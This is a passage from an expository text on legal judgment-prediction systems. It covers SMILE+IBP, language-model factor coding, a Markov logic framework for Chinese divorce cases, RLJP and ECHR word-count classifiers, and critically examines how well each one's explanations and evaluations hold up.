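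Those arguments read better than IBP's codes, but they are less dependable. They come from the same network that produces the prediction, so they accurately report which considerations the program used. However, they omit how much each one counted, and the weights can be unstable. Grabmair trained the program 121 times, leaving out a different case each time. Across those runs, the weight for one effect, that a noncompetition agreement protects the plaintiff's confidentiality, was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so the same sentence about the agreement could describe a major reason in one run and a negligible one in another.

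The program's written arguments can also be wrong. Grabmair considers them plausible and free of fallacies, but in the *ILG Industries* example the program has the defendant argue that disclosing the information to outsiders strengthened the plaintiff's position. The sentence is grammatical and uses the right legal terms, but such disclosure weakens a plaintiff's trade secret claim. Grabmair did not compare the arguments with those in the actual judgments, and did not expect them to match very well.

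## SMILE+IBP: predicting from the text of a case

IBP predicts from a list of factors, which somebody has to write for the new case and every precedent. Trade secret opinions usually run from two to twenty pages, though *National Rejectors*, the precedent that IBP used in *Dynamics*, runs to 48. Much of the text concerns other matters, such as jurisdiction or how long an injunction should last. In *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, Brüninghaus and Ashley (1999) attributed the limited use of case-based programs to the effort of reading these opinions.

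They built SMILE (short for Smart Index Learner), which learns from cases that people have already coded for factors and then looks for the same factors in new text. SMILE+IBP combines the two programs. It takes a written summary of the facts and returns a prediction with IBP's usual explanation.

### Learning from sentences

Brüninghaus and Ashley first trained standard learning programs on the words of whole opinions, along with the factors that applied in each case, to learn which words indicated which factor. The programs failed for most factors. Brüninghaus and Ashley thought that the opinions contained too much irrelevant text, and that filtering it out would take far more examples than the roughly 150 cases in CATO's collection.

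The researchers then switched to sentences, marking those that showed a factor in CATO's existing case summaries, which were each about a page long. One summary concerns a restaurant owner called Mason, who accused the Jack Daniel's distillery of taking his recipe for a drink, Lynchburg Lemonade. It says that no other establishment had duplicated the drink, although experts claimed that this would be easy. That sentence shows one factor for Mason, that the product was unique, and one for the distillery, that a competitor could have reverse-engineered it.

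Small words like "not" and "other" can change the meaning of such sentences. According to the *Mason* opinion, one could *not* order the drink anywhere *other* than at the plaintiff's restaurant. Text classifiers of the time routinely discarded words like these as uninformative, and without them the sentence seems to mean that the drink was sold everywhere.

In a first trial with six of the 26 factors, a decision tree program found factors with precision of 30% to 61% and recall of 50% to 82%, depending on the factor. Adding a legal thesaurus, which lists "covenant" and "contract" as synonyms, helped the program recognise unique products. It did not help with security measures, because companies protect their secrets in too many practical ways for a legal thesaurus to cover.

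The summaries also made the task easier than it would be in real use. Their writers had CATO's factors in mind and restated the facts that mattered, so they had already done part of the work of identifying the factors in each case.

### Three ways to represent a sentence

The summary of the *ICM* case contains the sentence "Newlin copied some files from ICM and brought them with him to DTI." It shows a factor that favors the plaintiff, namely that a former employee brought development materials to a competitor. The developers compared three ways of giving such a sentence to a learning program.

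| Representation | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| Plain words | and, brought, copied, DTI, file, from, him, ICM, Newlin, some, them, to, with |
| Roles | and, brought, copied, defendant, from, him, information, plaintiff, some, them, to, with |
| Grammatical patterns | defendant copy; copy information; copy from plaintiff; defendant bring; bring with him; and several more |

When a case is represented by the plain words of its text, names are useless at best, since Newlin is unlikely to appear in another case. They can be misleading, because IBM is the plaintiff in two unrelated CATO cases.

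The second version replaces each name with its role in the lawsuit, so that thefts of files from different companies are described in the same terms. It still loses word order, so it cannot distinguish "plaintiff sent a letter to defendant", which may show that the plaintiff disclosed its secret in negotiations, from "defendant sent a letter to plaintiff", which does not.

The third version keeps this difference by recording pairs of grammatically related words, such as a subject and its verb. Weber, Ashley and Brüninghaus (2006), in *Textual case-based reasoning*, call these pairs propositional patterns and describe them as capturing who did what to whom. The patterns also record some negation. SMILE found the factor in the *ICM* sentence using either roles or patterns, but missed it using plain words.

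In the experiments, experts replaced the names by hand because the developers wanted to compare the representations without the errors that an automatic replacement program would add. This is reasonable, but it means that the two better versions started from text that a person had already partly interpreted.

### From sentences to factors

SMILE has a separate classifier for each of the 26 factors. To train the classifier for security measures, for example, it uses every sentence marked with that factor as a positive example and all other sentences as negative ones. Given a new case, SMILE splits the summary into sentences and runs all 26 classifiers on each. It assigns a factor to the case if that factor's classifier accepts at least one sentence. IBP then uses the list of factors as if a person had assigned them.

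Under this rule, small error rates add up. The summaries averaged about 14 sentences. If each classifier wrongly accepts only 1% of sentences, the chance of at least one false alarm in a summary is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%, for each factor. If 20 factors do not apply to the case, SMILE would wrongly add two or three of them on average. In an opinion of 500 sentences, nearly every classifier would raise a false alarm.

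The main evaluation, in 2005, used leave-one-out testing on 146 of CATO's cases. It compared the three representations under three learning methods, which took about 35,000 runs and several weeks of computing. The table gives the F1 for finding factors, averaged over all 26.

| Learning method | Plain words | Roles | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.211 | 0.280 | 0.261 |
| Decision tree | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.147 |
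| Naive Bayes | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.085 |

These are poor results. A program would score 0.28 if it found 28% of the factors and was right about 28% of those it reported. The main difficulty was a shortage of examples, since some factors had fewer than ten marked sentences. Naive Bayes did fairly well only on security measures, which had 198 marked sentences, and found nothing for most of the other factors. Nearest-neighbour classification works better for rare factors because it needs only one similar sentence. With that method, roles and patterns both scored higher than plain words, but the difference between roles and patterns was not statistically significant.

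### How well did it predict?

The developers then gave IBP the factors that SMILE had found with the nearest-neighbour method. They scored the predictions with the harmonic mean of coverage, the share of cases for which IBP made a prediction, and accuracy on those cases.

| Cases | Plain words | Roles | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.585 | 0.600 | 0.703 |
| Plaintiff won | 0.645 | 0.678 | 0.689 |
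| Defendant won | 0.459 | 0.440 | 0.724 |

Patterns were clearly better than roles for predicting outcomes, although they were no better for finding factors. The average over 26 factors gives trivial and decisive factors equal weight, but IBP does not. Patterns tended to do better on factors that favour the defendant, such as disclosure in a public forum, where it matters who did what. The four knockout factors that Grabmair lists for IBP all favour the defendant, so finding those should help IBP more than finding most others.

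The developers compared SMILE+IBP with a biased coin that predicts a win for the plaintiff as often as plaintiffs actually win. The coin scored 0.66, significantly less than SMILE+IBP's 0.703. They rejected the usual comparison, always predicting the more common winner, because a lawyer who did that would tell every plaintiff to sue and every defendant to settle.

Leaving the rule out makes the program look better than it was, though the objection to using such a rule in practice is fair. If SMILE+IBP answered every case, a score of 0.703 means it was right in 54% of them. If its accuracy and coverage were both 70.3%, it was right in 0.703 × 0.703, or 49%, of all cases. Any other combination of accuracy and coverage that gives the same score falls between these two figures. Plaintiffs won 61% of the contested cases in Grabmair's version of the collection. If their share was similar here,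 always predicting the plaintiff would have been right more often than SMILE+IBP and would have scored about 0.76.

SMILE+IBP has two advantages over that rule. It predicted about equally well whichever side had won, and it could abstain. The developers report that its accuracy on the cases it answered was more than 15% higher than the coin flip's.

IBP predicted far better from hand-coded factors. Its results on 186 hand-coded cases, converted to the same measure, come to about 0.96. The collections differ slightly, but not enough to explain the drop to 0.70 with SMILE. The developers later called IBP's results strong and SMILE's much weaker, and said the combination was not good enough for practising lawyers.

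They also tried to predict the winner directly from the text, without factors. The classifier predicted a plaintiff win in 85% of cases, and it was as likely to predict a defence win when the plaintiff had won as when the defendant had. They concluded that predicting directly from the text was not possible, which was too strong a conclusion to draw from one learning method and 146 cases. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) describes a large body of later work that does predict outcomes directly from text. The test does show that, with so few examples, even badly coded factors were more useful than none.

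### How a reading error turns into a legal explanation

In *National Rejectors*, a manufacturer accused former employees of using its drawings to make a competing product. The court found that the employees had improperly used the drawings, but ruled in their favor because the company had never treated the information as secret. An expert coder found seven factors in the case summary. SMILE also found seven, but only five were correct. The table lists the four mistakes.

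| Factor | Favours | Expert | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique product | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
| Disclosed in a public forum | Defendant | Yes | No |
| Security measures | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| Defendant reverse-engineered the product | Defendant | No | Yes |

SMILE missed the public disclosure because of a parsing error. According to the summary, the shapes of the parts "were all publicized" in patents, catalogues and brochures. The program that analysed the sentence parsed "all" as the subject and the verb as active, so the patterns it produced were useless. When the developers simplified the wording, SMILE found the factor.

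IBP correctly predicted a win for the defendants from the expert's list, because all the factors on secrecy favoured them. It abstained when given SMILE's list. The developers found this encouraging, since an abstention warns the user that a person should look at the case. But this abstention resulted from a mismatch in coding conventions rather than from anything in the dispute. SMILE's training sentences could show both "security measures" and "no security measures" in one case, if the company had protected some things and neglected others. IBP therefore searched for precedents with both factors and found none, because CATO's coders had treated the two as mutually exclusive.

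IBP's output for the case also contains a false statement. It sets aside *CMI*, which a defendant had won, partly on the ground that the plaintiff in *CMI* had disclosed its information in a public forum and National had not. National had done exactly that. The argument looks like a lawyer's distinction, but it relies on a difference that did not exist. (It made no difference to the result here, because the output gives other grounds for setting *CMI* aside.)

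A missed factor can also lead to a confident prediction with no warning. Suppose a company keeps the formula for a glue in a safe, and a customer signs an agreement not to disclose it, but the company's own brochure prints the formula in full. The customer starts making the glue, and the company sues. The table shows what IBP concludes if SMILE finds the facts about the safe, the agreement and the brochure, and what it concludes if SMILE misses the sentence about the brochure. In the table, public disclosure counts as relevant to value, as it did for IBP in *National Rejectors*.

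| Issue | All three facts | Brochure missed |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable | Defendant | Plaintiff, by default |
| Kept secret | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| Confidential relationship | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| Used | Plaintiff, by default | Plaintiff, by default |
| Prediction | Defendant wins | Plaintiff wins |

Because no factor on value remains, IBP by default treats that issue as conceded. The company's lawyer then reads that the company took security measures, the customer promised confidentiality, and nobody disputes that the formula was valuable. Each step is legally sound and follows from the list of factors, but the explanation leaves out the brochure. IBP does not abstain either, because the only evidence for the defendant is missing from its input.

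### What "interpretable" means with two stages

IBP's explanation remains faithful in a narrow sense, since it lists the steps that led from the factors to the prediction. It leaves out how SMILE got the factors from the text, which is where most of the mistakes happen. Mumford and colleagues criticize factor-based explanations for omitting why the facts amount to a factor, and that omission is much more serious when a statistical classifier makes the decision.

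Under the nearest-neighbour method, SMILE assigns a factor because a sentence in the new case resembles a marked sentence from an old one, so it could have explained this stage quite well by showing the user both sentences. For the simplified sentence in *National Rejectors*, the closest match was a sentence from *Dynamics* about features publicised in a conference paper and an advertising brochure. Any lawyer could judge whether that comparison is fair, but the printed output gives only the factor codes.

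Showing the sentences would expose false factors, such as National's supposed security measures, but not missed ones, because SMILE has no sentence to show for a factor it didn't find. To find those, someone would have to check the summary against the list of 26 factors, which takes a few minutes for one page but is the work SMILE was supposed to replace.

### Language models as coders

SMILE needed marked sentences for every factor. A large language model can work from a written definition instead, which avoids the shortage of examples that made Naive Bayes fail. Santosh and colleagues argue that such models ease the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", the effort of getting expert knowledge into a program.

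Early tests were encouraging. Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data ...*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 guidelines like those human annotators get and had it analyse how court opinions interpret legal concepts. It did about as well as well-trained law students. Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?*, came closer to SMILE's task by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether a sentence in an opinion described a factor. People then confirmed or rejected the answer. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 gives human coders a useful starting point, based on the agreement between the models, law students and an expert standard.

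Confirming a suggested factor is much quicker than searching an opinion for factors. But if reviewers look only at the sentences the model has labelled, they can't catch the ones it missed, and the glue example shows how much damage a missed factor can do.

Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, tested how well a program can predict outcomes from factors that a language model has coded. They used 174 American opinions on whether the police had reasonable suspicion of drug trafficking when they detained a driver. The factors were facts such as nervous behaviour or an implausible travel story. Courts had found reasonable suspicion in 71% of the cases, so accuracy alone would have been misleading. The study used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead:

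MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the correct predictions of "suspicion" and "no suspicion", and FP and FN are the wrong ones. A perfect predictor scores 1. Guessing and always predicting the more common result both score about 0.

The next table shows how well two standard learning methods predicted the courts' conclusions from different codings of the opinions. The codings differed in who listed the factors and who then found them in the opinions.

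| List of factors | Coder | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' list | Expert | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Experts' list | Llama 3 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Experts' list | GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Model's list, refined by a person | Llama 3 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Model's list, refined by a person | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |

With the experts' list, Meta's Llama 3 came close to the human expert, while GPT-4o did much worse. The study held back a fifth of the cases for testing, which is about 35, so small differences mean little. Suppose 25 of those cases have suspicion and 10 do not. A program that gets 23 of the 25 and 7 of the 10 right has an MCC of 0.64. One more correct answer among the 10 raises it to 0.72, a bigger change than the gap between Llama 3 and the expert. Both language models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so automatic coding has probably improved.

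The last two rows matter most for judging how much human work the method needs. Where no statute or court has listed the factors, legal scholars may read hundreds of cases to draw up a list. Here a language model proposed rough factors from 50 opinions, and a person who did not know this area of law tidied them up after reading three opinions and a set of guidelines. With Llama 3 as the coder, this list predicted as well as the experts' coding under one learning method and clearly worse under the other. When language models also did the tidying, the scores ranged from near zero to 0.36. A little human work on the definitions therefore improved the predictions a lot, at least with Llama 3, and nobody had to code each case by hand.

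Cheaper coding does not remove the problem of hindsight, because the models still work from written judgments.

A program like IBP also needs factors to be coded more accurately than one might expect. *MBL* had six factors. A coder that finds each factor 95% of the time, independently of the others, finds all six in only 74% of such cases (0.95⁶). At 99%, it finds all six in 94%.

The highest published agreement figure is close to that level, but it comes from an easy test. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, used CATO's 26 factors. One language model wrote thousands of passages of two to four sentences, each meant to express a particular factor. A second model labelled the passages, and a third settled disagreements. The human checker agreed with the models' labels on 217 of 220 sampled passages (98.6%).

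Zhang and Ashley had kept only passages in which the models confirmed the intended factor, which removed the unclear ones. A simple classifier that used single words and pairs of adjacent words also separated the passages almost perfectly. SMILE's plain-word version, a broadly similar method, had an F1 of at most 0.21 on summaries of real cases. The two studies use different measures, but the contrast suggests that the invented passages are far easier to classify than what judges write. The 98.6% result is therefore weak evidence of performance on a twenty-page opinion that discusses the evidence on both sides.

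The study's main aim was to find out whether a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, contain information about the factors. If they do, developers might be able to check why a model assigned a factor. In three small open models, simple classifiers could identify all 26 factors from the activations. Zhang and Ashley also broke the activations down into thousands of separate features. For each factor, they looked for the single feature most likely to rank a passage with the factor above one without it. For the best features, this likelihood was between 86% and 100%.

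A feature can score well without matching the legal definition. In the smallest of the Qwen models, the same feature number scores best both for the factor that someone could reverse-engineer the product and for the factor that the defendant actually did. A feature that responds to any mention of reverse engineering would score well on both. But a defendant who copied stolen drawings has no defence merely because an honest competitor could have taken the product apart. SMILE confused the two factors in *National Rejectors*, where the company's vice-president had testified only that a skilled mechanic could measure the parts.

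## Weighted rules for Chinese divorce cases

SMILE had too few marked sentences to learn from. In *Research and Design on Cognitive Computing Framework for Predicting Judicial Decisions*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by having experts write patterns that find facts in the text of a case. A statistical model then learned from tens of thousands of Chinese divorce judgments how much each fact counts. The program predicts whether a Chinese court will grant the divorce, who will get custody, and who will pay maintenance and the court fees, whereas Split Up predicted how an Australian court would divide a couple's property.

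This program combines text patterns, classifiers and weighted logical rules. "Cognitive computing", a term for software meant to mimic the brain and help people make decisions, explains little about it. Li and colleagues wanted ordinary people to be able to describe a case in their own words and understand the answer. The program should recognise domestic violence, for example, whether a person writes "beating" or "maltreatment".

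### From a sentence to a variable

The framework has three layers, and the first consists mainly of the hand-written patterns. A concept is a list of expressions. "Bad habit", for example, covers gambling, drinking and taking drugs. A relation combines several concepts. The relation for having a bad habit matches a party to the case, followed within five words by a word such as "often", and then by a bad habit.

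"The plaintiff often drank heavily after marriage" fits this pattern, so the program sets a variable called "havingbadhabit" to 1. Legal experts defined the variable so that 0 means nobody has a bad habit and 1 means somebody does. The pattern identifies the plaintiff as the drinker, but the variable does not record this. A case brought by a man who drinks therefore gets the same value as one brought by a woman because her husband drinks. A judge deciding custody would want to know which parent drinks.

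The published pattern also easily produces false matches, such as "the plaintiff often warned their son about drinking", which has the same three elements in the same order. An expert could narrow the pattern using the pattern language's operators for excluding unwanted wording, but could exclude only exceptions they had thought of.

The second layer extends the patterns. One method finds synonyms that the experts left out by comparing the contexts in which words usually appear. Another trains a neural network to recognise a concept from the words around it. For relations, Naive Bayes and a second neural network learn to distinguish sentences that express a relation from those that do not.

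The patterns also label the training examples for relations. Sentences that match a pattern count as positive examples and the rest as negative, so people don't have to label sentences by hand. But if the pattern misses a sentence about heavy drinking, the classifier learns that the sentence shows no bad habit. SMILE made most of its mistakes in finding the facts, and Li and colleagues don't report how often their program finds the right ones.

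### Rules with weights

The third layer is a Markov logic network, which is a set of logical rules with a weight attached to each. Domingos and Lowd (2019), in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*, explain the idea as a softening of ordinary logic. In ordinary logic, a single exception makes a general rule false. In Markov logic, a state of affairs that breaks a rule becomes less probable but not impossible, and a higher weight makes a bigger difference. The probability of a possible state x is

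P(x) = (1/Z) × exp(w₁n₁(x) + w₂n₂(x) + …)

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i and nᵢ(x) is the number of times that rule holds in x. Z is the total of the exponentials for all possible states, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. When each rule applies once to a single case, n is 1 if the rule is satisfied and 0 if it is broken.

Take two invented rules:

- If the defendant was violent, the court grants the divorce (weight 1.2).
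- If the defendant opposes the divorce, the court refuses it (weight 1.5).

Suppose a violent husband opposes his wife's petition. Whatever the court does, it breaks one of the rules.

| Outcome | Violence rule | Opposition rule | Summed weight | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | Satisfied | Broken | 1.2 | 3.32 | 43% |
| Refused | Broken | Satisfied | 1.5 | 4.48 | 57% |

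If he agrees to the divorce, the opposition rule's condition is false. In logic, an if-then rule with a false condition is satisfied whatever the outcome, so this rule adds 1.5 to both totals and cancels out. That leaves only the violence rule, and the chance of a divorce rises to 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%.

This is the formula for the single neural node used to weigh the missing inventory and the photographs in the deposit dispute. When the facts are known and the rules only connect facts to one yes/no outcome, a Markov logic network is a simple statistical classifier written in logical notation. Its advantage over the larger neural networks is that each weight belongs to a named fact or combination of facts, so a lawyer could in principle read it.

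### What "induction rules" means here

Li and colleagues describe their predictions as interpretable because the program supplies the "induction rules" it applied. In machine learning, induction usually means working out general rules from examples, as CN2 did for the invented welfare benefit. Here, people wrote the rules and the program learned only their weights, which all started at 0.1. Methods for learning the rules themselves exist, but Domingos and Lowd advise using expert knowledge where it is available, so writing the rules by hand was a reasonable choice.

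The experts' formulas leave much unspecified. One links having a bad habit to the judgment, but not to a particular outcome. A plus sign in the formula makes the program learn a separate weight for every combination of values. The habit variable has two values and the judgment has three (granted, rejected or settled out of court), so this formula stands for six rules. They include both "if someone has a bad habit, the court grants the divorce" and "if someone has a bad habit, the court rejects it". Another formula, which connects the spouses' feelings and the number of children to custody, stands for 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 rules.

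The experts therefore decided which facts might matter, while the direction and size of each fact's effect came from the judgments. In CATO, by contrast, the developers decided which side each factor favoured.

Because of this design, showing a user one rule at a time could be misleading. If "violence leads to a divorce" has a weight of 1.2 and "violence leads to a refusal" has a weight of 0.9, only the difference of 0.3 affects the choice between those two outcomes. A user who saw only the first rule would think violence affected the prediction much more than it did.

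The six rules also include some for absent facts, such as "if nobody has a bad habit, the court rejects the divorce". Leaving gambling and drinking out of a description can be enough to lower the plaintiff's predicted chances, so a full explanation would have to list the absent facts that affected the prediction as well as the facts the program found.

### The test

The researchers randomly selected 50,000 of 695,418 divorce judgments, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. They compared the framework with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. This classifier used word counts, with extra weight for words that appear in few judgments, and was limited to the 2,000 most informative words or other features.

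| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive computing framework | 71.22% | 74.17% | 72.65% |
| Support vector machine | 64.82% | 68.64% | 66.67% |

The publisher's page for *Research and Design on Cognitive Computing Framework for Predicting Judicial Decisions* lists a November 2019 correction, which changes only the issue number on the journal's printed cover and does not affect the results.

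The F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the divorces were granted, which Li and colleagues don't report. For *Automatic Judgment Prediction via Legal Reading Comprehension*, Long, Tu and colleagues (2018) took 100,000 divorce cases from the same public website, China Judgments Online, and found that courts had granted 51% of the divorces. If the share was similar in Li and colleagues' data, and the scores are for granted divorces, the framework was right in about 72% of cases and the support vector machine in about 65%. A program that always predicted a divorce would be right in only 51% of cases, but its F1 would be 67.5%, slightly above the support vector machine's.

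The framework was not tested against a neural classifier, although several were available. Long and colleagues built one called AutoJudge, which takes the facts, the plaintiff's request and the relevant articles of law as input. It had an F1 of 83.4%, while the other neural classifiers in their test scored between 72.8% and 80.0%, and a support vector machine scored 55.6%.

These figures are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because AutoJudge predicts whether the court will support each request, including requests for custody or compensation. But they suggest that a support vector machine was a weak baseline for 2018. The framework's six-point lead is evidence that recognising facts works better than counting words, but not that weighted rules predict as well as a neural network.

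AutoJudge's explanation is a heat map that colours the words of the case by how much attention the network paid to them. Long and colleagues print examples only from cases that it predicted correctly. A list of named facts would probably be more useful to a divorcing couple, but Li and colleagues did not test this. They write that the output is very helpful to the general public, but they do not report that any member of the public read it.

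The framework learned from the facts that courts set out in their judgments, so it has the same hindsight problem as Issue-Based Prediction. One variable makes this worse because it records whether "mutual affection" has broken down, which is the main legal test for divorce in China. If a judgment contains that finding, the program needs little else to predict the result. Before going to court, someone can describe the quarrels, but the judge has yet to decide whether they amount to a breakdown.

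### A refusal that the listed facts do not explain

Li and colleagues give one complete example. A couple married in 2003 and had a son the following year. Their relationship was "so so", and they often quarrelled about family matters. In 2009 the husband had an affair. He beat his wife several times and paid no attention to their son, and she sued for divorce.

The program lists three facts: conflict between the couple, an extramarital affair and domestic violence. It then makes four predictions:

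| Question | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will the court grant the divorce? | No | 53.45% |
| Who gets custody? | The wife | 59.14% |
| Who pays maintenance? | The husband | 60.72% |
| Who pays the court fees? | The wife | 86.61% |

All three listed facts seem to support a divorce, and Chinese law treats domestic violence as proof that mutual affection has broken down. The output therefore lists the wife's best arguments and then predicts that she will lose. It uses legal terms but doesn't connect the facts to the refusal, and it contains nothing she could dispute. It omits the rules and weights that would make the connection, despite the claim that the program supplies them.

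The program may have predicted a refusal because the description mentions no gambling, drinking or long separation, and it may have learned that courts tend to refuse a divorce without them. The prediction could also be close to chance. With two possible outcomes, probabilities of 53.45% and 46.55% mean that the summed weights for refusal exceed those for a divorce by only ln(53.45/46.55), or about 0.14. That is only slightly more than 0.1, the starting value of each weight. A small change to one weight could reverse the prediction, yet the text output is simply that the claim "is rejected". A program that could abstain might have done so here. Li and colleagues don't report what the court decided.

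The four predictions are also inconsistent. Long and colleagues point out that a Chinese court that refuses a divorce does not consider the other requests, so it would make no order about custody or maintenance. A careful reader could take the second and third lines as applying only if the court granted the divorce, but the output doesn't include that condition.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their program treats the outcomes as independent, and plan to improve this. Markov logic is well suited to modelling dependence between outcomes. According to Domingos and Lowd, predicting labels that depend on each other is one of its most common uses. A heavily weighted rule that a refused divorce comes with no custody order would remove the contradiction, but the custody variable would first need a value for "not decided".

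### Why a court might refuse anyway

Research on Chinese courts offers another possible explanation. Michelson (2022), in *Decoupling*, analysed almost 150,000 divorce trials from all 252 basic-level courts in Henan and Zhejiang provinces and found that judges routinely refuse a first petition and usually grant a later one. The legal scholar He Xin learned of the same practice in 2004, when a judge mentioned it in casual conversation during his fieldwork in Guangdong province (Sixth Tone, *Want a Divorce?*). No statute requires this practice. A spouse whose petition fails can normally file again after six months.

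Refusing a divorce is quick because the judge doesn't have to divide the property or decide who gets the children. It also fits the official aim of keeping families together. In the chapter *Divorce Denials* (2022), Michelson reports that courts in Henan refused 72% of first petitions that alleged domestic violence, and courts in Zhejiang refused 86%. He then estimated by how many percentage points various circumstances changed the probability of a refusal, holding the other circumstances he measured constant.

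| Circumstance | Henan | Zhejiang |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff alleges domestic violence | +1 | +1 |
| The defendant opposes the divorce instead of agreeing to it | +51 | +47 |
| The plaintiff says the couple have separated | −10 | −8 |
| The plaintiff gives up property or custody | −32 | −23 |

An allegation of violence made practically no difference (the figure for Zhejiang is not statistically significant), while the defendant's opposition mattered most. The description in the printed example includes the violence, but not whether the husband opposed the divorce or whether his wife had petitioned before. Li and colleagues used about 50 of more than 600 possible factors and published only a few of them. One of these is whether either spouse still has feelings for the other, which may partly stand in for opposition, but none covers an earlier petition.

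If the program cannot distinguish first petitions from later ones, its 53.45% may be an average of two very different refusal rates. Suppose that two-thirds of the cases with these facts are first petitions, and that courts refuse 70% of those and 20% of the later petitions. The overall refusal rate would then be about 53%, which is accurate for the whole group but about 17 points too low for a wife filing her first petition and 33 points too high for one filing again.

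This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Michelson did not study the framework or its training data. His figures also concern allegations of violence, which judges often dismissed for lack of evidence, while the framework was trained on facts stated in court judgments. Courts may well grant more divorces when they accept that the violence happened. But Michelson describes cases where the plaintiff could prove the violence and the judge still held that the couple might be reconciled.

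The pattern would not have been visible in the judges' written reasons. Michelson counted words in the part of each decision where the court explains its ruling. Terms such as "violence", "fault" and "odious habit" appeared in only 4% of decisions on first petitions, although about three in ten plaintiffs had alleged violence. The term for mutual affection appeared in more than 90%. A program that learned to write reasons from these decisions would state in nearly every case that the marriage could still be saved.

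The habit of refusing first petitions influences decisions but is not a legal reason for them, so no judge could properly cite it. The wife probably needs to know about this habit most, because she could then try to get her husband's consent, or plan for a second petition and for somewhere safe to live in the meantime. The program's list includes only quarrels, an affair and violence.

A program trained on old judgments can also become outdated when courts change how they rule. *Tracing the Origins of the Divorce Twofer to Heavy Caseloads*, another chapter of Michelson's book, reports that courts nationally refused about 30% of the divorce petitions they ruled on between 1990 and 2006. By 2018 they refused 62%. *Decoupling* records that the Supreme People's Court prohibited the online publication of divorce decisions from 1 October 2016. Developers have since had less material for updating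 their programs.

### Rules drafted by a language model

Later researchers combined logical rules with stronger text-reading programs. Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Judgment Prediction via Injecting Legal Knowledge into Neural Networks*, built logical rules into a neural network for disputes over loans. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *RLJP*, used language models to write the rules for a program that predicts the applicable article of law, the charge and the prison term in Chinese criminal cases.

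To draft a rule for a charge, a language model reads up to three decided cases on that charge under the same article. It summarises what they have in common, such as the offender's behaviour, the consequences and the state of mind, and writes this as a logical condition for the charge.

The program then tests each rule on cases that are easy to confuse because they have very similar facts but different legal results. A language model applies the rule to each case and answers yes or no. Another model compares the reasoning behind the right and wrong answers, selects which parts of the rule to keep, and rewrites the rest. The program repeats this, always starting from the best version so far, until the rule is accurate enough or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

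For a new case, BERT, a small neural language model, first picks the ten most likely answers. A larger model then checks the facts against the rule for each candidate. Zhang and colleagues kept a tenth of about 82,000 cases for testing, and also tested incomplete versions of the program on them. The table shows accuracy.

| Version | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 82.4% | 28.1% |
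| First drafts of the rules | 83.1% | 39.7% |
| Refined rules | 96.0% | 54.7% |
| Refined rules, but no shortlist from BERT | 45.6% | 17.5% |

For charges, the first drafts were almost useless, and BERT did better on its own, with 89.1%. The improvement came from testing the rules on confusable cases and revising them. This resembles the way Možina and colleagues improved their welfare rules by asking an expert about the most troublesome case, except that here a language model took the expert's place. (The results for articles of law are less clear. The paper gives RLJP's accuracy as 88.1% in one table and 91.3% in another, and a rival program scored 91.1%.)

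The term "induction" fits RLJP better than the divorce framework because RLJP learns the content of its rules from decided cases. But the method may not transfer easily to divorce. Long and colleagues note that applying an article of criminal law indicates the crime, whereas a court can cite the same article of civil law whether it supports or rejects a request. Cases with the same charge therefore have more in common for a model to summarise than divorces that a court granted.

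The two programs also differ in how directly their rules determine the prediction. A Markov logic network calculates the prediction from its weighted rules. RLJP includes its rule in the instructions to a language model, which may follow the rule, misinterpret it or reach its answer in some other way. The last row of the table shows that the prediction also depends heavily on BERT's shortlist, which the rules don't explain.

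The program scores much lower without the rules, which shows that they influence its answers in general, but not that any particular answer followed from the rule printed beside it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the program's interpretability sufficiently. A simple check would be to find a case in which only one condition of a rule rules out the charge, delete that condition, and see whether the answer changes.

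## Two approaches to the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Researchers have built learned classifiers and a hand-written rule model for this court, and tried them on some of the same cases. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers on the words of the court's judgments. In *An explainable approach to deducing outcomes in European Court of Human Rights*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2020) responded with a model that applies rules to a lawyer's answers.

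Most people who apply to the Court never get a judgment. The Court first checks whether an application is admissible, which requires, among other things, that applicants have already tried the courts in their own country. Aletras and colleagues report that in 2015 the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and delivered 891 judgments on the merits. Their program covers only cases that passed the admissibility check, so it is little help in predicting the most likely result of a new application, which is that the Court rejects it or strikes it out.

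### Counting words

Aletras and colleagues collected 584 cases in English on three articles of the Convention. For each article they chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would be right half the time.

Their program splits a text into sequences of one to four words and keeps the 2,000 most frequent. It also sorts these sequences into 30 groups, called topics, by putting together those that tend to occur in the same cases. The classifier is a support vector machine, not a neural network. Once trained, it only has to calculate a weighted sum:

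score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each x is the frequency of a word sequence or topic in the case, each w is a learned weight, and b is a constant. The program predicts a violation if the score is above zero.

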